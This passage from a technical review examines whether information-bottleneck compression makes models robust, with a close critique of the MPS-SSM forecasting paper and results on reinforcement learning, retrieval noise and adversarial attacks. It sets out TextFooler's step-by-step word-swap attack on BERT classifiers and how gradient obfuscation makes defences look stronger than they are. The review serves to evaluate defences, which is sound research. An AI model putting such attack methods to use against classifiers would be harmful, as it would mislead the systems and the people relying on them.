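If β is too large, the loss is lowest when the code equals the prior for every input. Alemi and colleagues found that the error on handwritten digits rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. Above that value, the code held less than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, too little to tell ten digits apart. If β is too small, training shrinks the noise towards zero, the network becomes almost deterministic, and it overfits. In the token method of Behjati and colleagues, increasing the penalty merges the letters into fewer vectors, then into a single one, and finally leaves only the uninformative prior.

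The useful range of β depends on how predictable the target is. In the ideal case for the invented monitor, where the objective uses the true mutual information, the penalty on even a heavily blurred code outweighs its predictive value once β exceeds 0.36, the square of the correlation between pulse and illness. If the pulse matched the outcome on only 60% of nights, the limit would be 0.04. A β that works for clean image labels could therefore remove all the information from a forecaster's representation.

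A code can be heavily compressed and still stay well above the collapse point. On ImageNet, where naming one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, Alemi and colleagues got their best accuracy with a code of about 45 bits. With β at zero, the code held more than 10,000 bits by the same measure and was slightly less accurate.

Collapse can also happen when β isn't especially large, if the decoder can predict well without the code. For example, a decoder that generates text word by word may predict the next word well enough from the words it has already produced. Alemi and colleagues (2017) showed this problem on artificial data whose true hidden variable carried 0.5 nats of information about each observation. Standard training, with β at 1, reproduced the data perfectly but used a code of only 0.0002 nats. When they instead fixed a target rate of 0.5 nats and minimised the distortion, the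 code recovered the hidden variable. A target rate also helps when several solutions are equally good at the same β, because it selects one of them. Samaddar and colleagues deal with that ambiguity by squaring the information term.

Researchers usually choose β by trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. If those data come from the training distribution, this selects for accuracy on that distribution, regardless of accuracy under shift. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured how well a classifier transferred to new datasets, they tuned their settings on labelled examples from each one. Their results show what the method can do with a well-chosen β, but someone preparing for an unknown shift has no such examples to tune on.

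### How to tell whether the penalty did anything

Measuring I(X;Z) before and after training, with and without the penalty, does not show whether a network without noise has discarded information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in such a network I(X;Z) is infinite for continuous inputs and, with common activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU, constant for discrete ones. For example, with 4,096 equally likely inputs, almost any setting of the weights gives each input its own output, though the outputs may differ only in the tenth decimal place. I(X;Z) is then 12 bits before, during and after training.

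Earlier studies had nevertheless reported that information falls as networks train. They rounded each unit's output into bins and measured the information in the rounded values. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that the result depends on the width of the bins, and that with very fine bins the estimate rises to the constant. The coarser estimates track how outputs for inputs of the same class move closer together as training proceeds. This clustering may well matter for robustness, but it isn't a loss of information in a network without noise.

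Whether a network compresses its input during training also depends on its activation function. Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found a compression phase in networks with tanh but not in those with the widely used ReLU. Tanh flattens out at both ends, so it maps large positive and negative inputs to values near 1 and −1. They also found that networks can compress the task-irrelevant part of the input while the total information about the input rises. A study of robustness that measures only the total may therefore miss this compression.

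Even in a noisy network, where I(X;Z) is finite, the number of samples needed to estimate it well grows exponentially with the number of units in the worst case. For one small network, the guarantee of Goldfeld and colleagues required 4 billion samples, although 4 million were enough in practice. The variational penalty avoids this difficulty because it is an upper bound on I(X;Z), but the bound covers only the noisy code. If a model switches to the mean after training, as BERT with the bottleneck does, its code becomes deterministic and the bound no longer applies.

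Noise can change a network's accuracy even without an information penalty, so it is hard to attribute an improvement to the penalty. Goldfeld and colleagues trained digit classifiers with noise in the hidden layers and no information penalty. A network without noise made 50 validation errors on average. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely changed the number of errors (51), but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the number to 39.

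Many papers compare the full method with the same model at β = 0. This removes the penalty, which is the only term in the loss that favors noise in the encoder, so the noise variances shrink and the two models differ in both penalty and noise. The comparison still helps separate out the effect of the extra layers. On a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 67.9% for plain BERT, 69.6% with the added layers at β = 0, and 70.5% with the penalty, so about two-thirds of the gain was achieved without the penalty.

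A better control keeps the injected noise and drops only the divergence penalty. One trains the full model, records its final noise level, and trains a second model with the same layers and noise but no penalty. The scale of the means also has to stay fixed, for instance through a bounded activation function, or training will enlarge the second model's means until the noise is negligible. The fixed noise limits how much information gets through in both models, so any remaining difference in robustness comes from the penalty.

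## Does compression make forecasts more robust to noise?

*Rethinking Selectivity in State Space Models*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, provides the most direct test in forecasting. It adds a compression penalty to a selective state space model and calls the result the Minimal Predictive Sufficiency State Space Model (MPS-SSM). On one dataset, a strong penalty reduced the damage from sudden input spikes nearly threefold. But it isn't clear that compression was the cause. The proof that the model ignores noise has a gap, the penalty as described seems to reward keeping information, and several forecasting models without such a penalty also handle noise well.

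### How the model works

To make the hidden state both sufficient and minimal, Wang, Zhang and colleagues train the model to minimise

prediction error + λ·Î(U;h)

where U is the input history, h is the hidden state, and Î estimates the information h holds about U. The network is small. An embedding layer turns the readings into vectors, a single selective layer updates the hidden state, and a linear layer produces the forecast. The estimate Î comes from an auxiliary decoder, a simple feedforward network that reconstructs the input from the hidden state during training.

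According to one theorem, the state that minimises this loss approaches a minimal sufficient representation of the past. According to another, it doesn't respond to "non-causal" perturbations, meaning disturbances that carry no information about the future once the true signal is known.

### Spikes in the test data

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used eight public datasets. Four (ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2) contain hourly or 15-minute readings from electricity transformers. The others cover weather, electricity use, exchange rates and road traffic. The models forecast the next 96 to 720 steps, and the main score is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the forecast and the recorded value.

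The best penalty λ varied a lot between datasets. On ETTh1, the error fell as λ rose to 2 and then climbed again. The best value was 0.5 on Weather and 100 on ETTm2, although the experimental set-up doesn't list 0.5 among the values of λ. On ETTh1, the best λ also grew with the forecasting horizon. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that forecasting further ahead requires ignoring short-term fluctuations, and therefore more forgetting.

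The noise test added impulse noise (sudden spikes) to the test data and measured how much the error rose as a percentage of the model's error on clean data. On ETTm2, this percentage shrank steadily as λ grew, and at λ = 100 it was just over a third of its value with no penalty. The same λ also gave the lowest error on clean data, so the model's absolute error under noise was lower than with no penalty too.

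The result on ETTm1 is harder to interpret because the percentage rise in error from noise kept shrinking as λ grew, while the error without noise was lowest at a moderate λ of about 2. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend the moderate value for average performance and a λ of 100 as a "safe mode" for noisy surroundings. But a smaller percentage rise doesn't guarantee a better forecast. A model that always forecast the same value would have a rise of 0%, however large its error. Similarly, if noise raises one model's error from 0.30 to 0.36 (20%) and another's from 0.40 to 0.44 (10%), the second model has the smaller rise but is worse both with and without noise.

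The noise test compares MPS-SSM only with itself at other values of λ, so it doesn't support the further claim that the model outperforms existing ones in noisy conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also don't state how frequent or how large the spikes were. *EIDOS* (2026), which describes a general-purpose forecaster, gives more detail about its impulse test, in which each time step has a fixed probability of a spike, between 0 and 0.2. These details matter partly because spikes can do harm before they reach the hidden state. Many forecasters first divide a series by its own standard deviation. Suppose a series has a variance of 1, and spikes of +10 or −10 are added to 5% of its readings at random. The variance rises to 6, so the division shrinks the ordinary readings to about 40% of their usual size.

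### The model sees only the sum of signal and noise

The theorem about perturbations has a short proof by contradiction.

1. Write the input as u = s + ε, where s is the true signal and ε is the perturbation. Once s is known, ε adds nothing to the prediction.
2. Suppose the best hidden state nevertheless depends on ε.
3. Construct a rival state that depends on s alone.
4. The rival predicts at least as well and stores less information, so its total loss is lower. The first state can't have been the best.

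The proof's third step fails if the input doesn't determine s. It assumes that a sufficiently expressive model can compute the rival state, but that computation requires s by itself, and the model receives only the sum u.

Take a single reading in which signal and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The Kalman gain P/(P + R) is then 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so the best estimate of the signal is half the reading:

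½u = ½s + ½ε

Half of the estimate's variance comes from the noise. If the noise variance later rises to 4, the estimate's error variance rises from 0.5 to 1.25, which is worse than the error variance of 1 from ignoring the reading and always guessing zero.

Compression can't fix this, because s and ε in the example have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. Any representation computed from u holds exactly as much information about the noise as about the signal, so a penalty that removes some information about the noise removes the same amount about the signal. *Predictability-Aware Compression and Decompression Framework for Multichannel Time Series Data* (2025) describes the same situation for linear compression. If a matrix K compresses a signal S plus noise ε, the result is KS + Kε, which still includes noise unless K cancels it.

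A longer history reduces the effect of noise. If the signal stays constant over nine readings and the noise is fresh each time, the best estimate is 0.9 times their average, and its error variance falls to 0.1. Some noise still affects the estimate, but much less. Training on prediction error alone already favors this kind of averaging. In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang and Xing (2026) study selective state space models trained across many related prediction tasks. They prove that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the model's forecast converges to the best possible average forecast given the noisy readings. That forecast still varies with the noise because it is based on those readings.

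Spikes are easier to filter out than ordinary sensor noise, which blends into the signal. If ordinary readings stay between −3 and 3, a spike of 10 stands out, and a non-linear network can discard it almost entirely. The experiment with MPS-SSM therefore used a kind of noise for which the theorem is nearly true, and ordinary sensor noise would be a harder test.

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would cover only noise, not spurious features such as the type of watch. None of the eight datasets has a known spurious feature, so the experiments can't show whether the model ignores one.

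### When the best total loss isn't the best prediction

The proof of the first theorem contains a simpler mistake. Wang, Zhang and colleagues infer that the state with the lowest total loss also has the lowest prediction error, but the total loss includes a penalty on stored bits. Suppose one state has a prediction error of 0.10 and stores 3 bits, while another has an error of 0.20 and stores 1 bit. With λ = 0.1, their total losses are 0.40 and 0.30, so minimizing the total loss selects the second state even though it predicts worse.

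The proof also assumes that the prediction error can get arbitrarily close to zero, which is possible only if the past fully determines the future. This assumption fails for noisy series, where robustness matters most. The lowest MSE that Wang, Zhang and colleagues report for their model is 0.087, for exchange rates.

The theorem's conclusion holds in the limit as λ shrinks towards zero, provided a minimal sufficient state exists. But at any fixed λ, training may discard predictive information to reduce the penalty, so we can conclude little from the theorem about a model trained with λ = 100.

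### A penalty that may not compress

The more serious doubt is whether the penalty limits the information in the hidden state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on that information, but the term they add to the loss is the auxiliary decoder's error in reconstructing the input. Training therefore pushes this error down, and by the inequality of Alemi, Poole and colleagues, a lower reconstruction error raises the minimum amount of information the state must hold.

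Taken literally, the objective turns the model into an autoencoder when λ is large, which works against compression. If the software instead subtracts the reconstruction error, training makes reconstruction harder, which is the right direction, but it only pushes down a lower bound on the information. This doesn't limit the information itself, because the state could keep it in a form from which this particular decoder can't reconstruct the input. MPS-SSM also has no randomness in its hidden state, so for continuous inputs the exact mutual information is usually infinite whatever the value of λ.

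The reconstruction term may have reduced the damage from spikes by encouraging the state to keep a smoothed version of the input. A small state can't reproduce every detail, and squared error gives the most weight to movements that account for most of the variance. In many series these are slow trends and daily cycles. A state trained to capture them may react less to a single extreme reading. This explanation is speculative, but it would fit the ETTm2 result even if the state held just as much information about the input. To check it, one could train new decoders on the trained models' states and see whether they recover less of the input at λ = 100 than at λ = 0.

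### How strong were the competitors?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also credit compression for the accuracy of their model, MPS-SSM, on ordinary data, where they say it filters out random noise. On ETTm2 its MSE was 0.165 at 96 steps, against 0.222 for the next best model, and 0.358 against 0.385 at 720 steps. They call the advantage on datasets such as Electricity "overwhelming". MPS-SSM's MSE there was 0.151 at 96 steps, against 0.225 for PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments. But PatchTST was more accurate on ETTh1 at 96, 192 and 336 steps, and MPS-SSM was ahead only at 720 steps (0.463 against 0.466). On Traffic, at least one competitor beat MPS-SSM at every horizon. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to local patterns that matter for short forecasts, but PatchTST was still ahead at 720 steps (0.497 against 0.523).

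The wins look smaller beside the results in *KOSS*, where Wang, Tan and colleagues tested some of the same competitors on the same datasets. The table shows the MSE at 96 steps for MPS-SSM and iTransformer, a transformer that treats each variable as a token.

| Dataset | MPS-SSM | iTransformer in the MPS-SSM study | iTransformer in the KOSS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.151 | 0.232 | 0.148 |
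| Exchange | 0.087 | 0.172 | 0.086 |
| Weather | 0.157 | 0.202 | 0.174 |
| Traffic | 0.485 | 0.487 | 0.395 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.432 | 0.386 |
| ETTh2 | 0.295 | 0.312 | 0.297 |
| ETTm1 | 0.294 | 0.317 | 0.334 |
| ETTm2 | 0.165 | 0.222 | 0.180 |

With the scores from the KOSS study, MPS-SSM's large leads on Electricity and Exchange disappear, and its near-tie on Traffic becomes a clear loss. On Electricity, the two models tie at 0.178 when averaged over all four horizons. MPS-SSM keeps a lead on Weather and ETTm2. Differences in set-up, such as the length of history each model receives, may explain some of the gap between the two studies, and the discrepancy doesn't always favour MPS-SSM, for example on ETTm1. Still, a claim of "overwhelming" superiority should hold with either study's scores for the competitor.

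Wang, Zhang and colleagues also added their penalty to Mamba, PatchTST and the linear model DLinear. They don't report unpenalised scores alongside these results, but their main results include them for PatchTST and DLinear. They give no unpenalised score for Mamba, although they list it as a baseline. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the penalty appears to lower PatchTST's error from 0.360 to 0.328 and DLinear's from 0.448 to 0.420. But plain DLinear scored 0.386 in the KOSS study, better than the penalised version. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested these models on clean data, so the results don't show that the penalty made them more robust. They leave the detailed hyperparameters (the training settings) for a final version of the paper, which makes exact replication difficult.

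### KOSS: selection without a penalty

KOSS controls what it stores with a gate computed from the innovation, the difference between the new input and what the current state predicts. The same input can therefore have a large effect in one context and almost none in another.

Wang, Tan and colleagues tested this by having models memorise 16 tokens from sequences of 4,096 that included distractors resembling the relevant tokens. At the highest level of interference, 50% relative to the relevant tokens, KOSS got 79.2% right, compared with 13.5% for Mamba and 17.2% for S4, an older state space model with fixed parameters. Selection that uses context clearly helped, even without a term in the loss that penalises information.

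KOSS is less closely related to optimal filtering than its name suggests. In the classical Kalman filter for a linear system, the gain doesn't depend on individual readings, whereas KOSS learns a function from the innovation to the gain. This can be useful, but a large innovation may mean either that the underlying signal has jumped or that the sensor has failed. The model should update strongly in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

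On nine forecasting datasets without added noise, KOSS had an average error 3% to 36% below that of the next best model. Strangely, its error on Weather was 0.244 for 336 steps but only 0.172 for 720, although distant values are normally harder to predict. Wang, Tan and colleagues attribute such patterns to the gain stabilizing over time. They also tuned the input length for each task, which may have contributed. To test how much the gate matters, they replaced it with other components. They concluded that every replacement made forecasts worse, but in their results for Weather, replacing the gate with attention lowered the error at all four horizons, by as much as 31%.

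They also applied KOSS to aircraft tracking. They trained it on flight paths with a small amount of artificial noise, about 2% of each variable's standard deviation, and then ran it on real radar detections of eight aircraft. The detections had irregular gaps and false echoes. KOSS drew smoother and more continuous tracks than Mamba or a transformer. But they compared the plotted tracks only by eye, without measuring error, and every network's output also passed through an ordinary Kalman filter.

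### Noise tests on other forecasters

Other Mamba-based models withstand moderate noise even though they have no compression penalty. *MODE* (2026) combines Mamba with a continuous-time model. Even with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the ETTm1 data, its error rose by less than 10% at every forecast horizon except the shortest. *UniMamba* (2026) reports a rise of less than 10% on ETTm2 with noise of standard deviation 0.3. In *FLDmamba* (2025), a model with a smoothing kernel lost less accuracy than S-Mamba, another Mamba-based forecaster, when 10% or 15% noise was added to ETTm1. Removing the kernel made the model less robust.

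Models other than state space models also show the benefit. *Rethinking Patch Based Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Semantic Structured Partitioning* (2026) describes a patch-based forecaster whose error grew more slowly under Gaussian noise than that of PatchTST, iTransformer and TimesNet. Its error also stayed lower when up to 30% of the input values were missing. *From Observations to States* (2026) trains forecasters to predict a learned internal description of the series. With 30% of ETTh1 values missing, this lowered PatchTST's error from 0.504 to 0.476. In a separate test on clean traffic data from 862 sensors, the method improved accuracy both when the description had fewer dimensions than the data and when it had the same number, so the improvement didn't require fewer dimensions. However, a description with as many dimensions as the data could still contain fewer bits.

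A selective gate also does not always adapt to changing conditions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of daily stock market data. The gate behaved almost identically in rising, falling and sideways markets. After the researchers removed inputs that overlapped with the definition of these market types, features extracted from the hidden states (F1 score 0.398, where 1 is perfect) identified the type no better than a simple classifier working on the raw inputs (0.435).

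Results under one kind of noise may not carry over to another. *SynTSBench* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of forecasters on artificial series, though no state space models. TimesNet was the most accurate under very strong Gaussian noise. N-BEATS was unremarkable under strong Gaussian noise but among the least affected by outliers and short pulses, which raised TSMixer's error by 342%. A test with spikes alone, like the one for MPS-SSM, is therefore weak evidence about robustness to noise in general. *Transformer Modeling for Both Scalability and Performance in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) warns that Gaussian tests may overestimate robustness, because real noise can be sparser and more disruptive.

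### Measuring the noise that gets through

Forecasts are usually scored against future readings that are themselves noisy. No model can predict that noise, so the scores can obscure how well a model filters noise. Because Tan and colleagues generated their own series, they could also compare each forecast with the clean signal.

In their hardest test, the noise had ten times the variance of the signal. TimesNet's error against the noisy readings was 1.033 and PatchTST's was 1.086, a difference of about 5%. Against the clean signal, the errors were 0.025 and 0.082, so PatchTST's was more than three times as large. A flat line at the signal's average would have had an error of about 0.10 against the clean signal, so PatchTST recovered very little of it. The usual datasets don't include a clean signal, so this comparison can't be used to tell how much of MPS-SSM's published accuracy comes from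 filtering out noise.

In *DropoutTS* (2026), ordinary forecasters sometimes improved and sometimes got worse as the noise in their artificial training data increased, because noise obscures the signal but also discourages overfitting. DropoutTS adjusts the amount of dropout for each example. At the highest noise level, it cut the average error of Informer, a transformer, by 44%. This supports the general idea of limiting how much information a network can carry when its input is unreliable. It also suggests comparing MPS-SSM with an unpenalised model that has well-tuned dropout, to see how much of the threefold improvement remains.

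*What If We Let Forecasting Forget?* (2026) measures reliance on noise more directly. Its model, MS-FLOW, limits how many links between variables a forecaster can use. The researchers added noise to randomly chosen channels of four road-traffic datasets and counted how often the model still selected those channels. MS-FLOW selected them less often than a model with random links or one that connected everything. The fully connected model uses noisy channels by design, so the comparison with random links is more informative. It shows that MS-FLOW learned which channels to avoid and didn't just use fewer of them.

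## Does compression help against distractors, corrupted text and deliberate attacks?

The best evidence that compression helps comes from agents that act on camera images, where much of the input is irrelevant to the task. Compression also seems to help with misspelled text, although the experiments are small. Most of the promising early gains against deliberate attacks on images disappeared under stronger attacks, and the main study on text doesn't include a comparable test.

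### A television behind the robot

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent with a camera also sees passers-by, changing light and television screens. In *RePo*, Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) describe an ideal case in which the scene has two parts, such as a robot's joints and the picture behind it. The reward and the joints' next position depend only on the joints' current position and the robot's action.

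Compression should have its best chance of working when the distractor is a video that starts at random and keeps playing whatever the robot does, because such a video is very close to a strict nuisance. (If the agent reacts to the video, the video is no longer independent of the reward, because it influences the agent's movements.) Two other conditions are also better than in forecasting. The camera shows the joints clearly, so the input almost determines the reward, and the bound of Achille and Soatto then leaves little room for nuisance information. The video also mostly occupies its own pixels, whereas sensor noise is mixed into the signal.

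RePo is a recurrent world model, a network that learns to predict the results of an agent's actions. Its compression penalty uses a prior predicted from the previous state and action, so encoding unpredictable content, such as a television picture, adds to the penalty at every step without helping to predict the reward. The main difference from Dreamer, an earlier world model, is that RePo doesn't have to reconstruct the image. Dreamer does, so the television picture is part of its target and therefore relevant input.

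Zhu and colleagues compared RePo with Dreamer and five other methods on six simulated control tasks with natural videos in the background. RePo learned faster than all of them and ended with higher rewards. With plain backgrounds, it only matched Dreamer's final performance and learned slightly more slowly, so its advantage seems to come from ignoring the video. A separate decoder, trained afterwards on RePo's states, could redraw the agent but very little of the background.

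They also tested a real robot in a furnished room, with two televisions along its routes showing random YouTube videos. RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of trials and Dreamer in none. But they trained each method only twice, so the exact figure is unreliable.

In another test, the image included a scoreboard with the agent's total reward so far. RePo's average reward was about 873 with the scoreboard and 869 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs, and its states didn't appear to record the score. Zhu and colleagues explain that the score isn't enough to predict future rewards and movements, which RePo has to do. The score may also have been redundant, because the agent's reward can already be inferred from its joints. The test doesn't show how RePo would treat a spurious feature that predicts reward better than the joints do.

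### A background the model has never seen

In the main tests, the videos were already playing during training. Zhu and colleagues warn that RePo may behave erratically if lighting or backgrounds change after training, because its image encoder then receives unfamiliar pictures. This fits the theory, since a background that never changes during training has zero entropy and the penalty gives the network no reason to learn to ignore it.

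Their remedy retrains only the image encoder, so that its outputs return to the range the rest of the model can handle. For agents trained on static backgrounds and then moved to video backgrounds, this nearly restored full performance within 50,000 steps on three tasks. The retraining used ten recorded runs with paired images, which showed the same movements against the old and new backgrounds. Such pairs are easy to produce in a simulator but much harder to get in someone's home.

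### Curiosity and the noisy television

Kim and colleagues tested Drop-Bottleneck on agents that earn a bonus for reaching places that look new. A screen showing random pictures always looks new, so a curious agent may keep watching it instead of exploring. The researchers filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with such a screen. The table shows the average reward in randomly generated mazes where the goal was far from the starting point.

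| What the screen showed | Without a bottleneck | With Drop-Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 33.0 | 42.7 |
| New animal picture after a certain action | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| New random pattern at every step | 11.7 | 29.1 |
| New random pattern after a certain action | 10.3 | 26.9 |

With the screen on, the ordinary agent lost between 55% and 69% of its reward, and the agent with the bottleneck lost between 32% and 37%. A version with the variational bottleneck scored from 22.3 to 25.4 with the screen on, so the benefit isn't limited to one penalty. Some of the remaining loss may be because only the bonus used compressed features, while the part of the agent that chose its actions still received the full image.

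The test mazes were new, but the screen had been on throughout training. The experiment therefore shows robustness in new mazes to a kind of noise that was already present in training.

Another experiment shows that noise can hide information without removing it. Kim and colleagues pasted handwritten digits over photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs. They then trained a second classifier to read the digits from the compressed representation. At a suitable β, the second classifier's error rose to about 90%, no better than guessing, while the error on the photographs barely changed. But when they replaced the variational bottleneck's random code with its most likely value, the second classifier could read many of the digits again. Drop-Bottleneck kept most of the digits hidden even without the randomness.

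### Paying for each observation

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, make information part of the reward. At each step, the agent receives

reward − λ·[log φ(z|s) − log m(z|z′,a)]

Here φ(z|s) is the probability the encoder assigns to the new code z given the observation s. The model m predicts the same code from the previous code z′ and the action a, and λ is the penalty per bit. If the encoder makes the code eight times as probable as the model did, the difference is log₂ 8 = 3 bits and the penalty is 3λ. The penalty is zero if the model's prediction already matches the encoder's.

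The agent can save bits by predicting better or by behaving in ways that require less attention. In simulated driving, compressed agents overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front, since nearby traffic takes more bits to handle. A forecaster can't save bits this way because it can't change what it will see next.

On a simulated walking task with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, the method earned a return of 3,562. A recurrent network with a variational bottleneck earned 1,978, and two methods that compressed each observation separately earned about 530.

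Eysenbach and colleagues then deleted observations at random, which none of the agents had experienced in training. Their compressed agent filled each gap with the code it had predicted. The agents they compared it with included the recurrent bottleneck and ordinary agents with a separately trained prediction model. All of them did about equally well with complete observations, but the compressed agent earned more reward when a large share was missing. This is better evidence of robustness to a new disturbance than the television tests.

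They also prove that an agent acting entirely on its own predictions gets at most R·√(C/2) less return than one that sees every observation, where R is the highest possible return and C is the information used over an episode, in nats. If returns can't be negative, the gap can never exceed R, so the bound is uninformative once C reaches 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. At 0.3 bits per observation, that happens after about ten observations, which makes the experiments more informative than the theorem.

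The compressed agents also coped better than an uncompressed one when the researchers made their bodies heavier or the ground more slippery. The nuisance argument doesn't explain this, because neither change adds irrelevant information to the observations. A more cautious way of moving might explain it. However, agents restricted to few bits often earn less reward on the task they trained for.

### Misspelled text

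Behjati and colleagues tested how well their letter-by-letter model could restore text in which they had swapped, deleted, inserted or substituted characters. It performed better than an ordinary transformer, and its advantage grew with the amount of noise.

Both models had trained on text with about 10% of the letters deleted, but not on the other kinds of error, so some of the robustness seems to have carried over. The researchers matched the two models' error on validation text with deleted letters. To do this, they trained the compressed model for 8,000 steps and the ordinary one for 2,500, and the longer training may have contributed to the difference. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 12 to 17 million parameters.

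### Irrelevant passages

Many language models now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and adds them to the model's input. Some of the documents are irrelevant. *ParetoRAG* (2025) cites earlier research in which answers got significantly worse as the proportion of noise in the retrieved text rose. It also cites a study in which passages that contradict the facts did the most harm.

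Compression should help more against irrelevant passages than against false ones. A passage about an unrelated subject is close to a nuisance, so a filter that keeps only predictive information should discard most of it. But if retrieved passages are usually right in training, what they state is highly informative about the correct answer. The filter would therefore tend to keep a passage's wrong answer to the question, unless it was trained to recognise unreliable passages.

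*An Information Bottleneck Perspective for Effective Noise Filtering on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) applies the bottleneck directly to retrieved text. The retrieved passage is the input X, the correct answer is the target Y, and the filtered text is the representation Z. Later methods also shorten or filter the text, but don't necessarily penalise the information they keep. *ACoRN* (2025) trains a summariser to withstand both irrelevant documents and factual errors. Its stated objective is to maximise the probability the language model gives to the correct answer based on the summary, with no separate information penalty. *ReFilter* (2026) filters the retrieved text token by token and reports robustness to noisy retrieval on the kinds of data it was trained on and on others. If such filters help, that supports discarding irrelevant text, but it doesn't show that an information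 penalty is the best way to do so.

### Attacks that swap words

An attacker can often change a text classifier's answer by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. One such attack, TextFooler, works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls.
2. It ranks the words by that fall.
3. Starting with the most important words, it tries similar ones and picks the replacement that lowers the probability most.

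Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, put a variational bottleneck between BERT and its classifier, much as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had done for small datasets. They tested it on short film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AGNEWS) and long film reviews (IMDB). The attacks could change up to 15% of the words. The table shows accuracy, in percent, under TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context.

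| Attack and dataset | Plain BERT | With the bottleneck | Best of five other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, SST-2 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 34.6 |
| TextFooler, AGNEWS | 9.1 | 68.6 | 65.0 |
| TextFooler, IMDB | 0.8 | 52.2 | 48.2 |
| BERT-Attack, SST-2 | 20.7 | 32.9 | 26.4 |
| BERT-Attack, AGNEWS | 13.3 | 60.7 | 63.1 |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | 0.1 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within 0.3 percentage points of plain BERT's. The bottleneck model achieved its gains without training on attacked examples. Most of the other defences use adversarial training, which adds deliberately harmful changes to the training data. Combining the bottleneck with one of them, FreeLB, raised accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack from 52.2% to 64.3%.

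These are large improvements over plain BERT, but the model is still highly vulnerable. Its 37.6% accuracy on SST-2 is below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two labels. When TextFooler could change any number of words, accuracy fell to 21.1%, compared with 5.6% for plain BERT.

It is also unclear why the method should work. Zhang and colleagues want to remove "non-robust" features, which they describe as highly predictive but easy to manipulate, but an information penalty doesn't target highly predictive features. It might still help if those features are redundant. In one example, the bottleneck model relied on the word "joyless", while plain BERT was distracted by "perhaps" and "the". This is consistent with compression removing weak cues, though a few examples can't establish it.

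### When the attack can't find its way

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. If the error hardly changes near the original image, or varies erratically, the gradient may not lead the attack to a harmful change even though one exists nearby. The defence then looks strong only because the attack failed to find that change.

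In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) found signs that bottleneck models had looked robust in earlier results because the attacks were weak. On handwritten digits, the models did well against a simple one-step attack. But the largest changes allowed were enough to turn every image plain grey, which should reduce any classifier to guessing, at 10% accuracy. The bottleneck models scored higher than that, so the attack had missed an obvious way to fool them. A stronger attack, with many steps and repeated random starts, reduced their accuracy to zero using smaller changes.

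On small colour photographs, even some undefended networks without a bottleneck appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network, which had scored 45.8% under a standard attack. Under a combination of stronger attacks, the undefended networks scored zero. The scores of the bottleneck networks, which used Fischer's variant, varied with the random seed, and the best was 15.8%. Compression may therefore give some protection, but Korshunova and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

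They also built an artificial problem in which compression ought to remove a fragile feature. The sign of one number, between −10 and 10, always gives the label. A second number, between −1 and 1, has the matching sign in 90% of cases. The second number is redundant and its sign is much easier for an attacker to flip, so an ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first. The trained bottleneck used both numbers, and shifting the second by 1 was enough to cause misclassification. The reason is unclear, but the approximations in the training method are one possible cause.

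The noise in a bottleneck can make gradients unreliable too. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a different defence, which adds noise to a network without an information penalty. The defence had passed a widely used list of five checks for hidden gradients. In one comparison, the noise raised accuracy under attack from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.7%, below that of the network without noise.

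One warning sign on the list, an attack that fails even with no limit on the size of its changes, casts doubt on some of Drop-Bottleneck's results. Kim and colleagues report that one attack on ImageNet photographs succeeded only 1.5% of the time at a well-chosen β, compared with 97.5% for the variational bottleneck at the same β. But the attack searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, apparently without a fixed limit. In principle, it could have turned each photograph into a picture of something else, so such a low success rate suggests that the search failed to find changes that would have worked. The model's randomness can't be the whole explanation, since the version without it resisted the attack about as well.

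The same doubt applies to Robust Predictable Control. Compressed agents got higher rewards than uncompressed ones when an attacker altered their observations, but the attack took only three gradient steps per observation, and the encoder it targeted was noisy. Eysenbach and colleagues claim only "a modicum of robustness" from compression.

### Does the objection apply to text?

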